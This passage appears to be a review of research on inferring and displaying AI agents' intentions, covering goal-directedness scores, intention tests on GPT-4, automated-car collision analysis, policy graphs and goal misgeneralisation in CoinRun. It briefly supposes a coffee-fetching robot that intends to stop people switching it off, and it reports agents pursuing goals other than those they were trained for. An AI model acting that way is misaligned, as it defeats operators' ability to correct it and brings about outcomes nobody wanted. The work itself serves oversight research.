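The score is only 0.19 bits because a single move is weak evidence of a goal, even when the mouse goes the right way three times out of four. The evidence adds up over many moves, so a hundred separate choices like this one would give about 19 bits, out of a possible 100. Scores from tasks of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable.

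Because H(p) is the same for p and 1 − p, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign for mice that do worse than chance. An operator display would need the sign, since otherwise it would show "cheese" for a mouse that avoids cheese.

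The score has two other reassuring properties. Doubling all the utilities leaves it unchanged, because halving β then gives the same policy. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets the cheese, its score for the cheese is always 0.

### Goals that fit equally well

Suppose the cheese always lies under a lamp. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time then scores 1 bit for "reach the cheese" and 1 bit for "reach the lamp". Mathematicians have proved that behaviour does not uniquely determine an agent's goals in much more general settings too.

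Sometimes the wrong goal gets a higher score than the right one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal in the far corner while wind blows it towards a cliff. They calculated the best policy for the environment's reward, then scored that policy both for the reward and for the best-predicting utility function a neural network could find. With a goal area of one square, the score for the environment's reward was 37.8 in natural-logarithm units. With three squares it fell to 16.8, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the fitted utility function stayed at about 34. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that assigned value only to those squares predicted it better than the environment's reward did. A display of the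 best-scoring goal would therefore have shown a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

The search for a utility function doesn't always find the best one either. With one goal square, it found a function that scored 34.3, lower than the true reward's 37.8.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score tends to favour nearer outcomes. If the mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only by determining where it ends up, its score for its final position is at least as high as its score for the cheese. They see this as an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome. The drawback for a display is that the score doesn't show whether the mouse wants to be in the corner or wants what is there.

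The observer also has to choose which outcomes to consider. If we count an agent's own actions as outcomes, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. If we leave out the outcome an agent is pursuing, its score can be misleadingly low.

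Finally, the score covers only the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ in little more than their first move can have very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish true goals from coincidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

### Aims and side effects

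A side effect that always accompanies an aim can score as well as the aim. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate the two by asking what the agent would do if the outcome would happen anyway. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also guaranteed the outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 3 and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0.

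- If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10. That is better than 7, so he intended to get the insurance.
- If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. He would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

Under the same test, a vehicle's muddy wheels are a side effect of crossing a wet field, because the vehicle would still cross the field even if the longer, dry road were also going to make its wheels muddy.

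Steps towards a goal do count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these were already done for it, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them. An operator would want to know that a robot intends to resist being switched off, even if the display's main line reads "fetching coffee".

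Some actions have several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would be enough together, with none that could be left out. The charity also signs Alice up for its newsletter, but the newsletter isn't in any such set because removing it makes no difference.

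Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but a broader legal notion counts their deaths as intended because they were almost certain. A display based on this definition would leave out expected side effects like these, so it would need to show them separately.

Their notion also differs from Bratman's. They define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. In the example of the two linked video games, their test would count hitting either target as intended when the player hits it, whereas Bratman denied that it was intended.

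What an agent intends depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way. Outsiders usually can't inspect a neural agent's beliefs, so researchers can also use a purely behavioural version of the test, making the outcome certain and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice after every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. These conditions are hard to meet. KataGo, for example, doesn't always make the best choice even on an ordinary Go board.

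The researchers tried the behavioural version of the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another case, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and it kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead.

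The test gave a strange result when the user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. Every test that works by telling a language model something has this problem to some extent, and the aspirin and banana results are convincing mostly because no other explanation fits them as naturally.

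### A collision with a pedestrian

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether an automated car hit someone on purpose. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, designed a measure for such cases. They start with a model of the car and its surroundings that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next. From any state, a program can then calculate the probability of a collision under three policies: P_max for the policy most likely to hit the pedestrian, P_min for the one least likely to, and P for the car's own policy. Two numbers follow:

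scope of agency: σ = P_max − P_min

intention quotient: ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.8, so the driver has a lot of influence, and the quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. On an icy road, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.85 and 0.94. The quotient rises to 0.9, but the scope of agency falls to 0.1. Almost any driver would have hit the pedestrian, so the high quotient is weak evidence.

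Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope of agency over a sequence of states. They also average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the driver had more influence. They leave some policies out of the comparison, such as stopping when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres, because it would be unfair to compare a car with one that hardly moves.

In their simulated accident, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing near a parked truck that blocks the car's view, and the road is slippery. The researchers required an average scope of agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. When the scope met that threshold, they counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The first car they studied had a quotient of 0.73 in the accident but a scope of agency of 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion.

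They then generated variations of the accident, changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there, until they had enough evidence or reached a limit of 100 sequences. They compared three driving policies this way.

| Driving policy | Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
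| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The variations were useful because the investigators had learned almost nothing about the first car from the original accident. More variations probably wouldn't settle the second case, because the driver had plenty of influence and the quotient seemed to be converging to about 0.53.

However, a high quotient doesn't show that the car was aiming at the pedestrian. A car designed only to arrive quickly, and which ignores people, might speed up towards a pedestrian just as a car trying to hit them would, and get the same quotient. Ward and colleagues' test would distinguish the two. If braking were also certain to end in a collision, a car whose only goal was to hit the pedestrian would have no reason not to brake, but the hurried car would still drive fast. It would be fairer to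 blame the hurried car's behaviour on negligent design. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method provides only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it doesn't cover what the car believes. A car that hasn't detected the pedestrian behind the truck doesn't intend to hit them, even if its quotient is high.

The method is also not yet ready for use on a neural driver. It needs an accurate model of everything relevant to the accident and a policy that specifies the car's choice of action in each state of that model. Even this simple scene, with a top speed of 5 metres per second, had about 120,000 states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave to future work agents trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many neural agents.

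*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis by Cano Córdoba, adds a definition of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some step onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is still possible and not yet practically certain. This is close to what an operator would want to know, and it sensibly allows the agent to give up on an outcome that has become too unlikely. But the definition is too easy to satisfy as written, because the step may be the last one in the sequence. If the sequence ends with a collision, the collision is certain by then, so the condition holds automatically and every car that hits someone counts as committed to hitting them. A usable version would need to require a high quotient over a longer stretch before the collision.

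### Whether the goal is really there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score like MEG measures how well a system fits the model somebody chose for it, rather than a property of the system itself.

Their most convincing argument is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It might want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later or just stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal, and we have no general way to decide from behaviour which conditions belong to it. In the mouse's grid, most of these goals predict the same moves, so they get the same score.

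They are less convincing about extreme cases. They point out that if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way as any to get it, so every mouse is equally goal-directed towards cheese. But MEG gives all these mice a score of 0, which seems right.

They also object that MEG treats everything except the agent as fixed or random. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one of them moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit, because most machines that need an operator share their surroundings with people or other machines.

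Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that very different weights can serve the same goal. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence about attempts to read a goal from a network's internals, because these usually use a single network's activations while it is acting.

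A follower of Dennett could accept most of this and reply that the intentional stance was only ever meant to give good predictions. That reply is reasonable but limited. Once we have chosen the outcomes, the candidate goals and the situations, the mouse scores 1 bit whoever does the calculation, and a rival description such as "it always turns left" scores 0. The score depends on our choices, but it isn't arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to people using these measures as practical tools if they state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. A display could do this by showing "heading for the cheese, in grids where the cheese is under the lamp".

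But the reply doesn't help an operator predict what the mouse will do after someone moves the lamp, because "reach the cheese" and "reach the lamp" had the same score until then.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. They concede that people may come to use agents in ways that today's simulations don't cover. An operator could use a simulation to see where the mouse goes when the lamp moves, but only if the simulation included moving the lamp.

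## A cooking game and recorded drives: computing intentions to show people

An operator needs to know what a machine is about to do, and a score for a whole finished run comes too late. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compute an agent's intentions at every step, so that a screen can show them while the agent works. The method uses only recordings of what the agent did and what happened next, without needing its network, its reward or any knowledge of how it was built.

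They tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make onion soup in a small grid kitchen. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still or interact with whatever is in front of it. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and take it to a serving counter. The team scores only when it delivers soup.

### Turning recordings into a graph

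The researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. A full description of the kitchen at one moment includes the position of every agent and object, and most of these descriptions come up too rarely to learn from, so the researchers replaced each one with a short list of predicates, simple statements that a person can read. Their most basic list covers what the agent is holding, how full each pot is and which action would take the agent towards each kind of item. With this list, two moments that differ only in the other agent's position count as the same state. Longer lists add the other agent's position and what it is holding.

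A program then counts how often the agent took each action a in each state s, which gives an estimate of the policy, P(a | s). If the agent held soup in front of the serving counter 200 times and interacted with the counter 190 of those times, the estimated probability of interacting is 0.95. The program also counts how often each state s′ came next, to estimate P(s′ | a, s), a simple world model. The result is a policy graph, a network of states joined by arrows, each labeled with an action and a probability.

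The choice of predicates matters a lot. If there are too many, most states appear only a few times and the probabilities are unreliable, but if there are too few, the graph can lose the distinction that the agent acts on. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives on at a traffic light only when it is green. If the predicates separate red from the other colours but lump yellow and green together, they cannot represent "go on green". Yet on a standard measure of how predictable the agent's actions are, this description scores better than one that singles out green, because green lights are rare in the example and hardly affect the average.

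### From a proposed desire to a number

The graph does not yet contain any goals, so a person has to propose them. The researchers call each proposed goal a desire, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states. For serving soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and a_d is the action "interact". They also proposed putting an onion in an empty pot and adding one to a pot that already had some.

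The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in state s will go on to fulfil desire d:

I_d(s) = Σ P(route) × P(a_d | last state of the route)

The sum covers every route from s to a state in S_d, except those that fulfil the desire along the way. The probability of a route is the product of P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s) over its steps.

Suppose an agent is carrying soup across the kitchen. From its current state it reaches the serving counter with probability 0.9, and otherwise it puts the soup down and never returns to it. Once at the counter, it delivers the soup with probability 0.95, and otherwise it wanders off for good. There is only one route to add up, so

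I_serve = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

A real kitchen has many routes, some of which loop, so the program works backwards. It gives each state in S_d the probability that the agent will take the fulfilling action there, passes part of that value back to every state that can lead to it, and then repeats this from those earlier states. It stops following a route when the amount left to pass back is very small, usually below 0.0001.

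This cutoff probably affects the results more than it seems to. The formula doesn't limit how long the agent may take. An agent that repeatedly serves soup will eventually serve some from almost any state, so its exact value for serving should be close to 1 nearly everywhere. Dropping small contributions removes many of the long routes, so the value is higher when a delivery is near than when it is far off. An operator would want that, but a time limit in the definition would be a better way to get it.

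Someone must first choose a commitment threshold C, and the screen shows a desire as an intention only if its value is at least C. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent carrying soup gets the line "intends to serve soup", but with 0.9 the line stays blank, although nothing about the agent has changed. In a later version of the work, *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) describe the threshold as a measure of how sceptical the viewer is. The threshold has little to do with commitment in Bratman's sense.

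Raising the threshold makes the displayed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour without a displayed intention. The researchers therefore report, for each agent, the share of the time in which it has an intention to display and the average probability that a displayed intention will be fulfilled. In SAT model terms, the screen would show a level 1 intention along with a level 3 chance of success.

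### Results from the kitchen

The best result came from a kitchen divided by a counter, with the onions and dishes on the left and the pots and serving counter on the right. The researchers had trained two agents together from scratch. With a threshold of 0.5, there was an intention to show for the agent on the right 77% of the time, and the average probability that it would be fulfilled was 91%.

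The agent on the left had no intentions, because it couldn't reach a pot or the serving counter and so could never fulfil any of the three kinds of desire. It was still useful, because it passed things across the counter, and the researchers note that somebody could add a desire for that.

In another kitchen, a blank display had a different cause. One agent was trained to cooperate with an imitation of a human player, and the pair scored about 102 points on average. But the cooperating agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any proposed desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concluded that its training had failed and that it was behaving randomly while its partner did all the work. The graph was useful here because this failure didn't show in the team's score.

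An operator looking at a blank line couldn't distinguish between the agent that had a purpose nobody had thought to propose and the agent that apparently had none.

In a small shared kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an intention to display only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. The researchers also tested an agent that chose its actions at random. When it had an intention to display, it was quite likely to fulfil it, because in a few states even random moves soon lead to success. But it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states. A high fulfilment rate is therefore not much evidence of purpose unless the agent also has intentions to display reasonably often.

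The later paper examines one state from the small kitchen in detail. The agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, but its value for serving is only 0.505. Its partner is standing near the dishes and often picks one up, then gets stuck because it has no soup to put in it. About half the time, the first agent gives up on serving and lets its partner serve instead. With a threshold of 0.5, the screen would still read "intends to serve soup", so showing the value beside that line would help.

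The graph can also answer follow-up questions. To explain an action, the program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention value:

Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

In this state, interacting with the pot raises the value for serving by 0.08 on average. To explain how the agent could serve the soup, the program repeatedly picks the next state with the highest value. The plan is to interact, go right, go down and interact again, with the value rising to 0.82, then 0.89, then 1. The first step looks much better in the plan than on average because the plan follows the best outcome at each step. The program computes this plan from the graph, and the method doesn't show that the agent has such a plan.

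Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also plotted the values over a whole game for the agent that had trained with the imitation human, this time in the divided kitchen. For about 80 steps, the plot showed no intention. Both of the agent's pots were full of soup, and its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of the dish the agent needed. Later the agent got some soup and stood next to the serving counter, but an onion was on the counter in front of it. The agent spent the rest of the game turning around and trying to interact with the onion. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while carrying soup.

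That state had not occurred in any of the 1,500 recorded episodes, so the graph had no value for it. This is a serious limitation for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. But the method does make the gap visible, so a display could show "no record of this situation" instead of a guess.

### Recorded city drives

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 drives from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from an autonomous vehicle in city traffic. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, with two frames per second. The researchers described each frame with eleven predicates, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was nearby. They wrote one list of safe desires, including keeping to a lane and braking for pedestrians, and another of unsafe ones,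 such as ignoring a stop sign.

With a threshold of 0.5, the car had at least one intention to display 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance of fulfilment. Most of these intentions were to keep to the lane, as every other desire came up fairly rarely. For instance, the car intended to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, with an 83.6% chance of fulfilment.

Lane keeping is also very easy to fulfil, because going straight, speeding up and braking all count as long as the car is moving forward in its lane with no turn coming up. At one point in a drive that the researchers studied closely, the value for lane keeping was 0.993. That prediction is likely to be right, but an operator can't learn from it whether the car is about to accelerate or stop.

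Six frames later the prediction was much less certain. The car was moving into a lane to its left when another vehicle cut in from the far left without signalling. The car was now straddling a lane line at low speed. The intention with the highest value, 0.589, was to change lane to the right, and the plan computed for it was to accelerate and turn right. Instead, the car braked, then finished moving left once the other vehicle had stopped trying to merge.

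The graph had no good explanation for the braking. Its best explanation was a 20% chance of raising the value for a left lane change by 0.008. Montese and colleagues say the likely reason is that the list of desires included neither avoiding a collision nor emergency braking. They plan to add such desires.

Adding them would explain the braking but might not correct the direction, because none of the eleven predicates records which lane the car came from. When a car straddles a line with its wheels straight, the graph can represent a move to the left and a move to the right in the same way, and 0.589 may mostly reflect how other cars in that position had behaved.

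Errors in the data can distort the values too. In the same drive, the intention to move left appeared later than it should have, and the researchers traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map. In a separate graph they built from night drives, the car never had an intention to approach a stop sign or ignore one. The cause might be poor detection in the dark, faulty labels or a lack of stop signs on the roads it used at night. Someone reading the display could easily take this for a fact about how the car drives.

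The definition also causes a problem at stop signs. The desire to approach a stop sign properly is fulfilled if the car brakes near the sign, and the desire to ignore it is fulfilled if the car does anything else there. A car that rolls towards the sign for half a second and then brakes fulfils both. A display could then show "will ignore the stop sign" and "will stop at the stop sign" together, each with a high probability. Both predictions would come true as defined, but no sensible driver intends both, and Bratman's requirement that intentions be consistent would rule the pair out. This may partly explain why ignoring stop signs was the most common unsafe intention, at 3.2% of the time.

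### Frequencies, choices and opportunities

An intention value is a form of behavioural attribution, expressed as a frequency calculated from past behaviour. A displayed value of 0.855 for serving soup means that an agent behaving as this one did in the recordings would go on to serve it about 855 times in 1,000. The number may no longer hold if the agent or the kitchen changes.

Even for the recorded behaviour, the fulfilment figures look somewhat better than they should. The researchers calculate them from the graph, by averaging the intention values of the states above the threshold, and don't test the graph on drives left out of it. If a state appears only once in the recordings and the car brakes there, the graph gives braking a probability of 1 in that state. A fairer test would count how often displayed intentions came true in drives not used to build the graph.

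The value also mixes how much the agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach, as Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. To separate the two, she proposes a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could get if it always chose the best actions for that desire.

In the soup example, suppose the agent turns away from the serving counter one time in ten, although nothing is in its way. It could have delivered the soup every time, so its potential intention is 1, and its actual intention of 0.855 shows some lack of interest. If it instead always heads for the counter but its partner blocks it one time in ten, its potential intention is 0.9, and its actual intention is close to that. An operator who wanted more soup would retrain the agent in the first case and move the partner in the second.

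This is close to the comparison behind Cano Córdoba and colleagues' intention quotient, and it should also help with the braking car. Montese says, as most people would, that the car wanted both to change lane and to stay safe, and that it put safety first when the two conflicted. Potential intentions might provide evidence for this description by showing which of the available desires the car's choices served. She presents this as work in progress.

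The list of desires would still come from people. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend this by arguing that people understand goals they have proposed themselves, while a program that searched for goals might find meaningless correlations. This is reasonable, and the graph does test each proposal, since it can show that an agent hardly ever fulfils a desire. But it can't rule out a goal nobody has proposed and, like the mouse's score, it can't separate an aim from a side effect that always accompanies it.

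### Recording what an agent expects while it learns

A policy graph predicts what an agent will do, but the agent may have learned to expect something else. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) set out to recover those expectations. They worked with agents that learn to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Such an agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

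Suppose one action leads to a certain reward of 5, and another gives an even chance of 10 or 0. The second is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

so a fully trained agent has the same value, 5, for both. Someone who looks up that number can't tell whether the agent expects a modest reward or is gambling on a large one. The value has added the possible outcomes together, and nobody can get them back out of the sum.

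Yau and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity in a proof. In their example, an agent can go up or down from its starting point, and on either branch it can then earn a reward of 2 by making the right choice. The starting point is worth 2 whichever branch the agent takes, so its value doesn't show which branch the agent expects to take. They conclude that no method can in general work out intended outcomes afterwards from an ordinary agent of this type.

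The proof covers only what the values contain. An observer with a simulator can still run the agent forward and see which branch it takes, and researchers can still look for plans in a network's activations. The theorem also doesn't conflict with policy graphs, which estimate what an agent will do, not what it expected.

An agent's expectations and behaviour can differ, though. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experiences. Running the second agent forward shows that it stops taking cards too early, but doesn't show why. It had learned to expect to go bust more often than it really would.

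To capture such expectations, they keep an outcome record during training. They call it a belief map and write it H. For each state and action, H stores a whole table of the later states and actions that the agent expects, with the expected number of visits to each. The training program updates it at the same time as the value, and in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*)]

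H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1 + γ H(s′, a*)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest estimated value in that state. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later events. The "1" is a table with a 1 at the current state and action and zeros everywhere else.

The gamble shows how this works. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1, and suppose the agent already knows that the winning state is worth 10 and the losing state 0. The first time it gambles, it wins. The value of gambling goes from 0 to 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the record's entry for winning goes from 0 to 0.1. The second time it loses. The value falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The entry for winning falls to 0.09, and the entry for losing rises to 0.1. Multiplying each entry by its reward gives

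0.09 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

which is the value again.

Yau and colleagues prove that this always happens for agents that store their values in a table. If Q and H both start at zero, multiplying the record H by the rewards gives the value Q at the start. Each update applies the same weighted average to both, so they still agree afterwards. After long training, the record for the certain reward would show one visit to the outcome worth 5, while the record for the gamble would show about half a visit each to winning and losing. A display could show this difference even though both actions are worth 5.

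They also tried the method on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. At one point, the records for its best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, as in the proof. At another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. An operator can use these records to see what the agent expects from an action it didn't take.

### The cost and limits of the record

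The record is much larger than the values it explains. Yau and colleagues also tested an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided its possible situations into 162 states with two actions each, so the agent needs 162 × 2 = 324 values. A full record has 324 entries for each value, or 104,976 in all.

A neural network can estimate the record instead of storing it in a table, but the network is still large. The layer sizes that the researchers list for this task imply that the network choosing the actions had about 68,000 weights, while the one estimating the record had about 4 million. Both are easy enough to train for balancing a pole on a cart. Nobody could list all the states for a car with cameras, and the researchers say their method suits small problems that are easy to draw. They suggest instead recording a few concepts that people understand, such as whether a chess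 move will lead to a pinned piece.

The proof also fails for neural networks because their weights start at random, so the record doesn't match the values at the beginning. In the taxi task, the network's records looked like fuzzier versions of the exact ones. Yau and colleagues warn that a network's record could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and then blame the wrong party for an accident. They add that one agent's record may not apply to another agent, even one trained in a similar way. If nobody kept a record during training, the only sure way to get one is to train the agent again.

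In a new situation, the record still shows what the agent learned to expect in training. If new road works block one of the taxi's routes, the display might keep showing that route until the taxi reaches the barrier. This would be a poor forecast, but it could help an investigator understand why the taxi went that way.

The record includes outcomes that the agent expects but does not intend, such as going bust at blackjack, although Yau and colleagues call its contents intended outcomes. A display that also used the rewards could mark which expected outcomes raise the action's value and which lower it. It would still need something like Ward and colleagues' test to separate aims from harmless side effects.

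### Whether purposes help people

People readily explain machines by their purposes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenes. In one, a blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians who had been hidden by a building. Participants described what the blue car did, explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal, said what had influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently.

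Even when asked only to describe the car, people mentioned its goals in 138 of 361 answers (38%). That may be an overestimate, because the researchers searched for certain phrases, and the most common was "wait to", as in waiting for pedestrians to cross. Some people who wrote this may have meant only that the car stood still until the pedestrians had gone.

Another 382 people then rated all the explanations except the plain descriptions. They rated explanations of why the car acted, and explanations of what had influenced it, slightly higher for quality than suggestions about how things could have gone differently. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. It also best predicted whether people felt an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. For the scene with the pedestrians, an answer about obeying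 traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

Half of the people who wrote explanations were told that the car drove itself, and the other half were told only that it was a car. The difference in what they were told had no measurable effect on how much their explanations seemed to be about goals, or on the explanations' quality ratings.

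Of the 986 explanations that people rated, 719 also combined at least two kinds of information, such as the crossing the car had detected and the pedestrians it was letting past. An explanation like "Stopping to let pedestrians cross" might therefore suit a display better than a purpose or a cause alone.

These results are good evidence of which explanations people like to read, but much weaker evidence of which ones help an operator, because people wrote all the explanations, the scenes were simple enough for the reason behind each action to be fairly clear, and no learned agent was driving. Gyevnar and colleagues say it remains an open question whether purposes help people predict what a car will do. They describe earlier experiments with a much simpler program, which judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. People in those experiments preferred to hear what would have changed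 the result, and in research of this kind such explanations also made people better at predicting the program. So people may like purposes best for cars but learn more from another kind of explanation.

*What did my car say?* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 people in which the car sometimes explained its decisions incorrectly. These mistakes made passengers less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with its explanations. Passengers also rated its driving ability lower, although it drove in exactly the same way.

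Passengers who react like this are being reasonable, since a driver who misdescribes the road may well have misread it. But a policy graph is separate from the network that drives. When the graph showed a lane change to the right for a car that was moving left, the graph was wrong, and the car's response to the danger was sensible. An operator who didn't know that the two were separate might take over from a car that was driving well.

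Montese and colleagues plan to study how their explanations affect non-experts' trust. Testing whether the explanations help people predict what the car will do would be at least as useful. Researchers could pause the recorded drives at random moments and ask people what the car will do next, showing the computed intention to only half of them. The pauses should include moments like the one when the other vehicle cut in, where the display would probably have made people's predictions worse.

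## Game agents trained to reach a coin or a piece of cheese

The recorded drives came from ordinary traffic and weren't arranged to separate goals that usually go together. Researchers have deliberately separated such goals in CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI built to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen before. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the agent must get past fixed and moving obstacles to collect a single coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels, so agents can train on many of them.

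In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels. The agent started on the left, saw only the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour.

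After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent was still good at getting through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

### How often it missed the coin

The failure rate is hard to measure because an agent running to the end of the level sometimes hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

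Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 altered levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agent differently.

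When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the altered levels. Doing so in more of the training levels helped further. The recordings on *coinrun videos* show a similar result for an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level. It learned to get the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where no coin had been during training.

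### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. An agent can also fail by losing its competence, for example by getting stuck or running into an enemy. Both failures can earn a reward of zero, but an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about outcomes nobody wanted.

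The reward matched the designers' goal, because the agent received it only for collecting coins. But in the training levels, heading for the end of the level earned the same reward as heading for the coin, so training did not favor the coin.

To make the definition precise, Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises if its reward in the new situation is low and if, on average, the agent descriptions give its movements τ a higher probability than the device descriptions do:

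p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They checked this on a 20 by 20 grid, using movements generated by simple rules instead of a trained network. As before, a lower penalty means a better prediction.

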